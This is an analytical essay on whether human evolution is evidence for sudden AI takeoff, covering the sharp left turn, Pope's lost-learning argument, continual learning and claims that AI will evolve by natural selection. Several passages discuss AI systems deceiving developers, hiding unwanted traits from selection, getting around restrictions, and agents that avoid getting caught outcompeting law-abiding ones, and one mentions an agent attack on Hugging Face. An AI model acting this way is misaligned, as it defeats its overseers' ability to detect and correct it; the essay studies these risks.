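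Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which examines what return an investment in thinking brings and whether a mind can reinvest that return in becoming smarter. *New report*, his announcement of it, proposes a way to interpret the growth of our ancestors' brains. Extra brain tissue can both help and harm reproduction, so selection should enlarge the brain only until the harm from another gram equals the benefit. If nothing else changed, growth would stop there. Since brains kept growing, another gram must have become more valuable, which Yudkowsky presumes was due to better wiring. The increase in size would then suggest that evolution was improving the brain's algorithms and that the returns on intelligence were rising.

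There are other possible reasons. A richer diet would have made brain tissue easier to fuel, and the skeptic in the 2008 dialogue suggests that large brains may have helped their owners attract mates. Returns in descendants also differ from returns in ability. In a society that uses language, a slightly cleverer speaker might have many more children without being much better at designing anything.

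Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted the gap between chimpanzees and humans but disputed what follows from it. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that later made humans powerful, such as inventing technology, doing science and building up a culture. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could therefore go unused for a long time, and progress looked sudden once selection began to favour those abilities. Similarly, a farmer who has bred sheep only for wool may get quick results when he starts breeding them for milk, because nobody has yet made the easy improvements.

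AI developers, by contrast, try to make useful systems all along. They adopt each easy improvement when they find it, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly than human power did. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that system will already have changed the world. He calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be very fast growth by historical standards, about 19% a year compared with roughly 3% in recent decades.

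Some who expect a jump reply that continuous selection can still leave an overhang, a large unused resource that produces a sudden gain once something makes it usable. Human success may have needed both the ability to work things out alone and the ability to learn from others. A species could get better at the first for a long time and gain little from it, until a small improvement in the second made the combination powerful. AI developers may face the same situation if two abilities are much more useful together than apart. Yudkowsky's reading of brain growth would also weaken Christiano's explanation, because if selection had favoured better brains for millions of years, a late switch in what it favoured would account for less of the human rise.

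Christiano's argument still weakens the chimpanzee comparison considerably, because it explains the human jump without any threshold in intelligence itself. Whether it also gives reason to expect smooth progress depends on whether the abilities that AI still lacks will be useful one at a time, which we cannot learn from evolution.

### Soares's sharp left turn

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument was about an AI that rewrites its own code. Nate Soares's 2022 version requires only ordinary training followed by a great deal of thinking. Byrnes quotes it at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Soares guesses that some team's AI will at some point generalise far beyond its training, and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. He thinks it probably will not need training in its most impressive feats, just as people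 reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

Under the training-run mapping, once training has produced a general reasoner, the reasoner's gains no longer depend on the training steps. Soares expects that the effects of safety training will not keep up with those gains. In the evolutionary case, evolution gave people hunger and sexual desire, which led to offspring in the ancestral environment, but people invented contraception once they could reason about reproduction.

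Byrnes says such a reasoner has to do three things: generate ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new data. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, improved at chess in a similar way by playing against itself, because the rules of chess determine who has won. In mathematics, proof-checking software can show whether a proof is correct. Business, law and military strategy have no such perfect test. People make progress there partly because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, and this judgement improves with practice.

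An AI that did all three, in any field, could in principle go arbitrarily far beyond what people know. Byrnes judged that the public models in the early days of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length, did not do this to any significant degree. As with GPT-3, whatever they worked out in use was lost afterwards. His three conditions make Soares's prediction easier to test, since researchers can measure whether newer systems accumulate their own discoveries. Pope argues that the human jump came from a new ability to pass on ideas, which language models already have. Byrnes thinks this leaves out two of his conditions, selection and accumulation.

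Yudkowsky and Soares used the history of our species again in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It opens with a parable in which gods compete for the planet, each on behalf of its own kind of creature. About two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that the game is almost won. The scorpion god asks how, since hominids have no armour, claws or poison. As in the 2008 dialogue, the reader knows what happened next and can see how hard it would have been to predict. The parable is mainly about how much power intelligence brings, and the book's case does not depend on very fast self-improvement. Its story of an AI takeover includes no runaway improvement of the kind Yudkowsky described in 2008.

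### How long fast growth could last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is willing to suppose that AI will come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. Many things grow quickly for a while and then level off. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

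Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the United States led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to less than one. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and argues that a cleverer angler will face the same problem. Suppose that in the earlier calculation the program's speed still rises in proportion to its quality, but the difficulty of each improvement rises with the square of the quality. After two years the program is only 2.4 times as good as when it started, compared with 11 times when difficulty stayed constant.

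Bottlenecks could slow growth as well. If nine tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous but the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only about ten times faster. An AI might improve its own code in an hour and then have to wait for people to build a chip factory or a power station.

Thorstad directs these criticisms at Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but one of them also applies to Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution. Chalmers compared the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person to suggest that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people can design. Thorstad objects that this comparison shows the returns at only one early point, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The growth of our ancestors' brains covers a longer stretch, from ape to human, but it also ends at the human level. Returns could have risen up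 to that point and fallen soon afterwards.

He also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. This evidence is weaker than it looks, at least for the games. In chess, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. There is no agreed scale of intelligence by which to choose between the two measures.

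Falling research productivity does not always stop progress either. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, although the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, because companies put far more people and money into the research. Thorstad considers such growth in staff and spending unsustainable. AI systems that can do research might supply many of the extra researchers, although they would still need chips and electricity. Thorstad also allows that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may not severely hinder going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The biological difference between chimpanzees and humans was small compared with the orders of magnitude he has in mind, so his objection leaves room for a short burst of improvement with large effects.

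## The objection that the human jump had a cause which AI training lacks

Thorstad doubts that fast improvement could last for long, whereas Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human history gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI at all. Pope accepts that human abilities rose abruptly by evolutionary standards, but he attributes the rise to enormous waste in the way animals learn. He argues that AI developers do not waste learning on that scale. The essay won a first prize in a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

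### What animals lose when they die

Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, as with Yudkowsky's cat. Natural selection only slightly changes the species' mix of genes in each generation. So each generation performs billions of steps of learning but passes on little more than the result of one step of selection.

Humans escaped this pattern when they became able to pass on a useful part of what they had learned. Pope compares culture to distillation in machine learning, because each generation supplies better "training data" for the next. In his account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly for a long time, but this had little effect on what the species could do until learning could build up across generations. Like Christiano, Pope explains the human jump without a threshold in intelligence itself, though Christiano attributes the jump to a late change in what selection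 favoured.

He illustrates the size of the effect with a rough calculation. Suppose that a brain makes two updates per second, that a generation lasts 20 years, and that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture:

updates in one generation = 2 per second × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion

updates that culture keeps = 1.26 billion × 1/10,000 ≈ 126,000

Evolution takes one step in the same 20 years. Pope rounds the result down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

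### Counting updates and measuring information

The calculation treats one brain update and one step of selection as equal amounts of progress, which they may not be. Someone who hears a familiar song for the hundredth time learns almost nothing, though their brain may still change. A child learning to walk and talk uses a great many updates to learn what the parents already knew, which adds nothing to humanity's shared knowledge. A single step of selection, by contrast, draws on the lives and deaths of a whole population and can shift the frequencies of many genes at once.

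AI training offers another reason for caution about counting steps. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that models learn from examples during training about a millionth as efficiently as people do. If that is even roughly right, two learners can gain vastly different amounts from the same amount of experience.

Pope allows for some of this. He chose a low figure for the share of learning that culture keeps, and he thinks a brain update probably accumulates information better than a step of selection. Even if a brain update carried only a thousandth as much information as a selection step, culture would still be 126 times faster than genes. The two would be equally fast only if it carried about 1/126,000 as much. The conclusion that culture is faster therefore holds even if his estimate is far off, and history independently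 supports it. The size of the gap is far less certain. His argument also depends on that size, because he next argues that AI development contains no unused resource nearly as large.

### How AI developers spend their computation

A training process that resembled evolution would start a new learner from random parameters, let it learn for billions of steps, make one small change to the design, delete the learner and begin again. Pope agrees that such a process would produce a jump as soon as the learners found a way to pass knowledge to their successors. But developers have no reason to train models this way, because they get better results by putting most of their computation into one large model than by spreading it over millions of tiny ones.

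Pope's main example is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI predicted some aspects of its performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and so avoided extensive tuning at full size. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation in total to tune the design as it did for the final training run. Researchers have also tried methods with an explicit inner and outer loop. One of these, Model Agnostic Meta Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop, but later work reached about the same performance after removing almost all of that loop.

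Developers do discard something when they train a new model from random parameters, but the loss is limited because each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest one, so reusing their computation perfectly would add only that much. If each model uses three times as much, the gain is 50%, still far below a factor of 100,000.

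For AI training to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, Pope thinks that a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an obvious inner learner whose own training goal does not mention human values or objectives.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process that shapes it.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

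In humans, the inner learner is the brain, which learns from prediction errors and from rewards such as pleasure and pain. Evolution does not interrupt this learning when a person learns something that will leave them with fewer descendants. Pope suggests that anyone worried they have built such a learner by accident should look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the outer process does.

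One reply to the essay claimed that the AI industry as a whole already meets the conditions. Many companies train models, and others copy the methods that do best on tests. Each training run involves vastly more optimization than this slow copying, and developers may not test a model thoroughly until its training ends. This reply uses the research-field mapping instead of the training-run mapping. Pope answered that a jump like the human one would still require some developer to suddenly gain five to nine orders of magnitude more computation than any before it, which he does not expect. The critic objected that a new algorithm could make one run much better than its predecessors without any such increase. Pope accepts that possibility, but a new algorithm would be a different cause, so the human jump would not be evidence for it.

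### The two routes to fast progress that Pope accepts

Pope therefore does not rule out a fast takeoff. He describes two ways AI systems could speed up their own improvement. In the first, they do AI research, and progress accelerates sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. In the second, they look for new training data that will give them useful abilities. An AI trying to get better at bioengineering, for instance, might gather and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists could.

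The first route has little in common with the human rise, because people became powerful without redesigning their brains. The second is more like culture, since the output of one generation becomes training data for the next. Pope still expects a smaller relative jump than the one culture produced, because neither route would suddenly release a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be less general. He thinks people became capable in many fields because science and other learning extended their "training data" to those fields, so an AI's abilities should broaden only as its data does.

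In a later reply, he explained how the second route could work. A model trained on existing data produces many outputs, a judge of some kind scores them, and the next model trains on the best. The cycle can continue as long as the scores track real quality. In most fields other than chess and formal proof, the scores eventually diverge from real quality, and the gains stop.

In some fields, the experience is also hard to collect. Patel asks why AI systems have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at programming, even though a program can easily check whether an order went through. He answers that a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task on identical copies of the software, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand copies practising the same purchase. Developers can build imitation websites, but this takes a lot of work.

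Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that such obstacles would only cause a delay. AI systems inside a data centre could first invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and developers could then gather the necessary data in a few months. This combines Pope's two routes, research and data. The argument works only if AI systems can find the algorithm without much new experience of the outside world. Some critics deny that anyone gets good at solving problems without slow, repeated contact with real ones.

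### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in October 2023. He first objected to Pope's standard of evidence. Pope had written that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause does not apply to AI, there is no reason to refer to evolution when forecasting the speed of AI development. Mowshowitz thought this standard would rule out nearly every argument from precedent, because past cases almost always differ from present ones in some of their causes.

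As a test, he supposed that civilization had taken millions of years of slow, steady gains to reach its present state. It would seem crazy, he wrote, to learn this and not change our expectations of AI at all. If that slow history would have been evidence against a jump in AI, the fast history that actually occurred must be evidence for one.

Mowshowitz also thought that Pope's two routes closely paralleled human history. He compared AI systems that do AI research to people who work out how to train other people, and AI systems that seek out data to adults who prepare lessons for children. If an AI could do research at a human level, at high speed and in many copies, he saw no reason why progress should not become orders of magnitude faster. Even if AI took over the work gradually, one role at a time, he expected the whole transition to take years at most, compared with decades for the information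 age and centuries for industrial civilization.

Pope replied that Mowshowitz had misread him, and he restated the argument in terms of probability. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Soares proposes that processes of this kind generally tend to produce sudden jumps. If the human jump was nearly certain given such a tendency and very unlikely without it, then the jump is strong evidence for the tendency. Pope thinks the jump was nearly certain either way, because so much learning was going to waste. In that case, the jump is not evidence for the tendency.

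To see how much this matters, suppose that someone starts with a probability of 0.3 that the general tendency exists, and that the tendency would have made the human jump certain. Bayes's theorem then gives:

new probability = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × q)

Here q is the probability of the human jump if there is no general tendency.

| Probability of the human jump without a general tendency | New probability of the tendency |
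|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

Soares's position corresponds to the top row and Pope's to the bottom. For a reader who gives each an even chance of being right, q is about 0.53, and the human case raises the probability of the tendency only from 0.3 to 0.45. So the human case loses most of its force as evidence even for someone only half convinced by Pope.

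This reasoning also applies to Mowshowitz's imagined slow history. If Pope is right, that history was almost impossible, and learning that it had happened would have overturned his whole understanding of how learning processes gain abilities. His expectations about AI would then have depended on whatever theory replaced it. If the slow history was that unlikely, its absence gives little reason to change any beliefs.

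A harder question is whether Pope can justify setting q close to 1. He proposed the mechanism knowing that the jump had happened, and almost any outcome can look inevitable afterwards. Mowshowitz later accepted that if the human jump was bound to happen, people should discuss what made it inevitable and stop citing it as a precedent. He added that for most people the causes are not obvious until they have seen the result. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit also disputes the biology, pointing out that many animals pass on some of what they learn. If Kulveit is right, wasted learning alone did not make a jump nearly certain, and q is lower than Pope believes.

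Pope also argued that in both evolution and AI, a stronger learning process that runs for longer makes more progress. For AI, this suggests only that larger training runs will keep producing better models. For human history, it predicts a leap, because culture suddenly made a vast amount of existing learning usable. The same cause may therefore have very different effects in two systems that are arranged differently.

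Pope illustrates this with a comic example, a car company called EVO-Inc. whose cars sometimes explode because its owners, "insane space clowns", fit landmines as hubcaps. He argues that other manufacturers should learn nothing about their own cars from these explosions. Mowshowitz disagreed even with this example. If a company that fitted landmines had come to dominate the car market, he wrote, that would be valuable information about whether to trust companies to notice obvious dangers. Mowshowitz is concerned with which kinds of failure have proved possible, whereas Pope's test is whether the same mechanism is present.

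Another critic complained that Pope had attacked a stronger claim than the one Soares made. On this reading, the sharp left turn does not require an extreme spike, because systems near human level can reflect on themselves and deceive people, and even a small, fairly gradual improvement in that range might let one outwit its developers. If so, Pope's figures count against a repeat of the human jump, but they do not show that AI will pass through the human range slowly enough for people to respond.

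### Long chains of reasoning

When Pope wrote his essay in April 2023, language models mostly gave short answers. Developers have since trained them to reason at length, beginning with systems such as o1. On a hard problem, a model may try an approach, detect an error and start again before it receives a score. A reader commenting on Pope's essay asked whether very long chains of reasoning now come close to meeting his three conditions.

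AI training can resemble human evolution in one respect, because a model can do a lot of useful work between corrections. But if a model writes 100,000 words before training gives it a single score, that is still about 12,600 times fewer steps than the 1.26 billion in Pope's estimate for one human generation. The two kinds of step are also only loosely comparable, because writing a word doesn't change the model's parameters.

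A second commenter argued that training also retains more information than evolution does. Training can adjust a model's parameters based on the contents of its reasoning, whereas a genome cannot record what an animal saw or thought. The model also keeps its learned parameters from one problem to the next. The same commenter expected developers to give up part of this advantage by letting models reason in internal numbers instead of words, which would make the reasoning harder to use as a training signal.

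*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay from September 2025, restates the dispute in terms of "slack", or how much an inner learner can do before the outer process corrects it. Evolution left brains with a lot of slack because each life provided little more than one noisy signal. The essay proposes measuring slack in AI systems, perhaps by counting unsupervised reasoning steps between rewards. On its account, a model that people rate after every answer would have little slack, while a system that chooses its own data and changes its own learning process would have a lot.

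This is a useful measure of supervision, but it does not measure lost learning, which Pope's explanation depends on. An AI that worked unsupervised for a year and saved everything it learned would have enormous slack but no lost learning to recover. A model could also be closely supervised and forget every conversation. Only this second system resembles the animals in Pope's account, and it is also similar to how most people use AI today.

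### What AI systems learn in use and then lose

A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so the model lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. In June 2025 Patel called this a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more optimistic.

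Patel has since written that AI laboratories are "throwing away the most valuable data", which closely resembles Pope's description of animals before culture. A model in use may adapt quickly to a new job, but the next copy starts without what the first one learned. If developers found a reliable way to keep that learning, they might be able to use experience that is now wasted.

For now, developers mostly use notes to store what AI systems learn while working. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes large collections of text files that software feeds back, when they seem relevant, to an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps. The results are often clumsy, as when a chatbot links a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. Agents can also share what they find while they work. In the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's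 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages, and some became leaders largely because of the information they had found and shared.

Notes can omit most of what matters in a skill. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel imagines a series of students learning the saxophone. Each student plays for one session and writes down advice for the next, who has never touched the instrument and tries to play after reading it. He argues AI systems that must rely on such notes will not do whole jobs as well as people do.

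Experiments with agents suggest that the quality of their notes matters greatly. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes one in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept only 10 and got much further. The newer model had saved plans and tested rules, and left out information it could already see. In another case, an agent had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but its software selected only six memory entries before each task appeared. The right rule was among them on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available, or about 26%. Both results suggest that simple changes to what agents save and retrieve can still bring large gains, which is some evidence of an overhang but not of its size.

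The opposing case is that models may not need to change their parameters in use. As Patel explains it before objecting, a new employee may take six months to become useful, but a future model might hold six months of experience in its context window, the text it can consider at once. Developers have found many ways to lengthen the window, and models have become better at learning within a session. If this continues, an AI could build on its own work for months without any change to its training. It would still lose what it had learned when the session ended, unless it passed the text on.

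Even if AI models lose many lessons from use, those lessons may not be as large an unused resource as the one in human history. Suppose a developer uses ten times as much computation to run a model for customers as to train it. If each operation in use taught the model as much as one in training, keeping all the lessons would multiply its learning by eleven. That would be a major advance, but Pope estimated a factor of about 100,000 for culture. Much of the experience would also be repetitive. Patel, who expects continual learning to be very valuable, thinks the first thousand copies of an AI consultant would learn a lot on the job and the next thousand would learn less.

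However, counting operations could understate the gain, for the same reason that counting brain updates was unreliable. A model may learn from one example in a session what would take thousands of examples in training. If so, the faster kind of learning is the one whose results are lost, as it was in animals. Developers would then need a way to put those lessons into the parameters more efficiently than ordinary training does, for instance by having the model generate many practice problems from each lesson. Nobody yet knows how well this would work across a wide range of jobs.

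Patel thinks that continual learning could cause an intelligence explosion spread across the economy, even without further progress in algorithms. A person learns one job at a time, but copies of a model could do many jobs and pool what they learned. He also claims that the lack of continual learning severely limits today's models. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz argues in response that models at roughly their current level could still transform society without it, because people would find more uses for them and reorganise work around what they can do.

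### A stock of culture that AI has not fully used

Another reader of Pope's essay accepted that culture caused the human jump, but doubted that AI had already gained its full benefit. Language models train on a large part of what people have written, yet they may so far have absorbed it rather superficially. Past some threshold of understanding, the same text might become far more useful to them.

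The reader's historical example was the scientific revolution. Much of earlier culture worked without anyone understanding why. For example, people followed elaborate rules for preparing food without knowing that the rules removed poison. Science requires at least some people to understand what they are doing, and it produced a new acceleration long after culture began. An AI that reached a similar understanding might recognise which of its sources were reliable, connect results from distant fields and choose what to study next. It could draw on the whole internet, so it might gain more from crossing the threshold than early humans gained from culture.

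Small differences in ability might then grow large. The reader imagined two pupils who score 95% and 100% on a school test. The stronger pupil reads slightly more, chooses better books and combines their ideas more cleverly, and by the end of university the gap is enormous. Similarly, a small improvement might let a model direct its own learning.

A reply to this suggestion raised two doubts. Moderately intelligent people who understand the scientific method can already use it well, so understanding it would not by itself make an AI far more capable than they are. Developers can also use each model to select or write training data for the next, which would spread the benefit over several generations. Pope had already noted in 2023 that language models were good enough for basic work of this kind.

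Pope's figures do not rule out this kind of overhang, because it depends on models making better use of text rather than on recovering wasted computation. Human evolution is little help in judging how likely it is, since no earlier species had text that it could read but not fully understand. Developers could look for it by training successive models on the same text and measuring whether small improvements in the learner begin to produce disproportionately large gains.

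## The claim that AI systems themselves will evolve by natural selection

Pope, Soares and their critics treat evolution as a precedent for what might happen in AI development. Proponents of the population mapping instead claim that natural selection will literally act on AI systems. They add that selection could change these systems far faster than it changes living things. Their main critics compare the process to dog breeding, in which people decide which animals reproduce.

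### Selection among competing AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) presents the best-known version of the argument. Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because armies, companies and individuals will adapt general models to their different needs. Inheritance, which he calls retention, requires only that each generation resemble the last in some way, so developers can meet this condition by reusing designs and data that worked before. He expects selection to occur because people will more often copy the systems that are more accurate, efficient or adaptable.

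His example of evolution outside biology is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic could show only simple pages. Later ones added video, tabs and pop-up blocking, and people downloaded the ones they preferred. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had an advantage because some websites required it, but it fell behind, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Its successor, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread even to a competitor.

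Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in the average = Cov(c, z) / c̄ + E(c × Δz) / c̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, c is the number of copies or offspring it leaves, c̄ is the average of c, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its offspring. The first term measures selection. Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so this term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the average change between parents and offspring, whatever its cause, weighted by number of copies.

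Suppose half of a group of AI systems score 40 on a programming test and the other half score 60, and people make three copies of each stronger system and one of each weaker one. Selection raises the average from 50 to 55. If developers also improve every copy by 20 points before releasing it, the average reaches 75, and selection accounts for only a fifth of the gain. The equation holds in both cases, so it does not show that selection is the main cause of improvement.

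Hendrycks expects selection to work quickly on AI because millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. At one generation an hour, the variant with a 1% advantage that took about 23,000 years to spread through a human population would need only 39 days. But each generation must last long enough to test the trait being selected for. If a billion generations passed in an 80-year life, each would last about two and a half seconds, which is long enough to find out whether a program runs but not whether it manages a company well.

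His paper is mainly about which AI systems would outcompete the others. He argues that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an organism's own information at the expense of others, whether or not it is intended. A cuckoo, for example, lays its eggs in other birds' nests, which gives it time to find more food and lay more eggs. Similarly, an AI agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to do better, and companies will copy it. If AI systems then help to design their successors, he expects those least constrained by their programmers to improve fastest and drift furthest from their original design. He accepts that unprecedented coordination between companies and states could prevent this by limiting the competition that drives it.

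### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry gave a related warning in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels. The three use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection. They think such systems may soon emerge from current methods.

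They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. In the ecosystem scenario, whatever helps a system persist and spread becomes more common, whether or not anyone wants it.

*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry's critical response to the paper, explains that examples of both breeding and natural selection already exist in software. Genetic algorithms, used since the 1960s, generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep those that score best and vary them again. Developers now use similar cycles to improve models and the instructions they give them. This is breeding, because people choose how the candidates are scored. In the simulation Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone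 choosing among them. Tierra has produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and evolutionary arms races, though only within a closed environment.

Müller and colleagues think that some newer methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programming agents. It selects one, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Better programming agents can write better modifications. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, and that an agent's score on them largely determines whether it has offspring. By that standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine automates much of a breeder's work, but people still set the goals.

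Short generations are only one reason to expect AI to evolve quickly. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that publicised the paper, notes that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to how bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance. A bacterium can take up a resistance gene that evolved in a very different kind of bacterium, without needing the right mutation to arise in its own line. A language model might similarly work out which ability it needs to copy itself or survive, find code that provides it, and add the code to itself.

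Müller and colleagues also question the usual focus on human-level intelligence. They argue that a more critical threshold may be the point at which AI is complex enough to evolve towards still greater complexity. They think crossing it could bring a "major transition" in evolution, a term Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced for changes such as the origin of multicellular life. Open Forum counts seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly 4 billion years, and doubts that present trends in AI amount to another. AI systems are becoming larger and more complex, but the same happens on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

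### Clear and marginal cases of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich think that we know too little about what evolution will produce even if a population meets Lewontin's conditions. They use a framework from a 2009 book by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with clear cases in one region and marginal cases elsewhere. Its dimensions include how accurately individuals reproduce, how smooth the "fitness landscape" is (whether small changes in design usually bring small changes in fitness), and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which reproduce but have no source of mutations. Even web browsers are a mixed case, since Internet Explorer owed part of its success to websites that required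 it.

AI systems differ from clear cases in several ways:

| | Clear Darwinian cases | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of mutations | Copying errors and the reshuffling of genes | Possibly copying errors, but also deliberate changes |
| Copying fidelity | High but imperfect: in complex cells, at most about one mutation per 10 billion DNA letters copied | Depends on the equipment, and can be almost perfect |
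| Transfer across lineages | Little, though bacteria are an exception | Extensive, as companies borrow methods and build on open models |
| Size of steps | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Foresight | None | Designers can partly predict what a change will do, and choose which systems to keep |

Boudry and Friederich do not decide which source of mutations will dominate, but the accuracy of digital copying suggests that most differences between AI systems will be changes that a person or another AI system chose to make. A computer can compare a copied file with the original and correct any errors, so few accidental changes will remain for selection to act on.

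If developers can take a method from a rival or replace an entire design, the gradual build-up of small improvements within each line of descent explains less of the result. Improvement can still be fast. Aircraft designers, for instance, have relied partly on trial and error and partly on their knowledge of aerodynamics, which lets them skip many designs that would fail. The features that make AI evolution fast in Müller and colleagues' account are therefore largely the ones that make it less Darwinian.

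Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. Engineers can use it to propose changes that are likely to work, but Boudry and Friederich think it matters more in choosing which results to keep. Even if every change were random, engineers who selected for obedience would get very different machines from those that would win an unsupervised struggle for computing power.

### The comparison with domestication

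Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. When domesticated animals escape and breed on their own, they go feral.

Hendrycks sets aside the difference between breeding and natural selection because Lewontin's conditions cover both. Boudry and Friederich object that his conclusion depends on this difference, because unguided selection is what tends to produce selfish animals. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. People also decide which AI systems to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

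A domesticated AI system may still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for their ability to kill would be breeding them too. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the results depend on what the breeders want.

Müller and colleagues find this less reassuring. In passages Boudry quotes, they argue that developers will select AI for cognitive ability, and so close the cognitive gap that lets people control other species. Breeders of livestock and crops mostly chose traits that had little effect on control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades and now far surpass every grandmaster, yet are no harder to control. Chess is a weak test, though, because skill at it is useless outside the game. An agent that writes software and operates computers has the skills it would need to get around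 restrictions.

Breeders may also fail to notice what they have produced. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in a million uses, for example, a test of 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of finding no failures, but a billion uses will produce about a thousand. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers will probably have to work this way, at some risk, and adds that breeders did the same for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Breeders have also had failures, including potato varieties that, according to Boudry and Friederich's paper, turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

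A capable AI might recognise how developers select it and conceal an unwanted trait. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already need selfish goals to do this, so such concealment does not explain how selfishness would evolve. Boudry adds that laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively, which selects against deception. But retraining removes only the deception that developers detect, so it could also favour deception that is harder to detect.

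### Whether markets undo the breeder's control

If each company gives its AI systems slightly more freedom because its rivals have, all of them may end up with systems they can barely supervise, even though none of them wants this. Hendrycks expects competition to overcome developers' preference for safe systems.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and they face strict regulation. An airline with a poor safety record may not survive. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements over the 1988 bombing of one of its flights over Lockerbie, which exposed serious security failures. Early critics of nuclear power predicted that competition would erode safety standards, but nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced.

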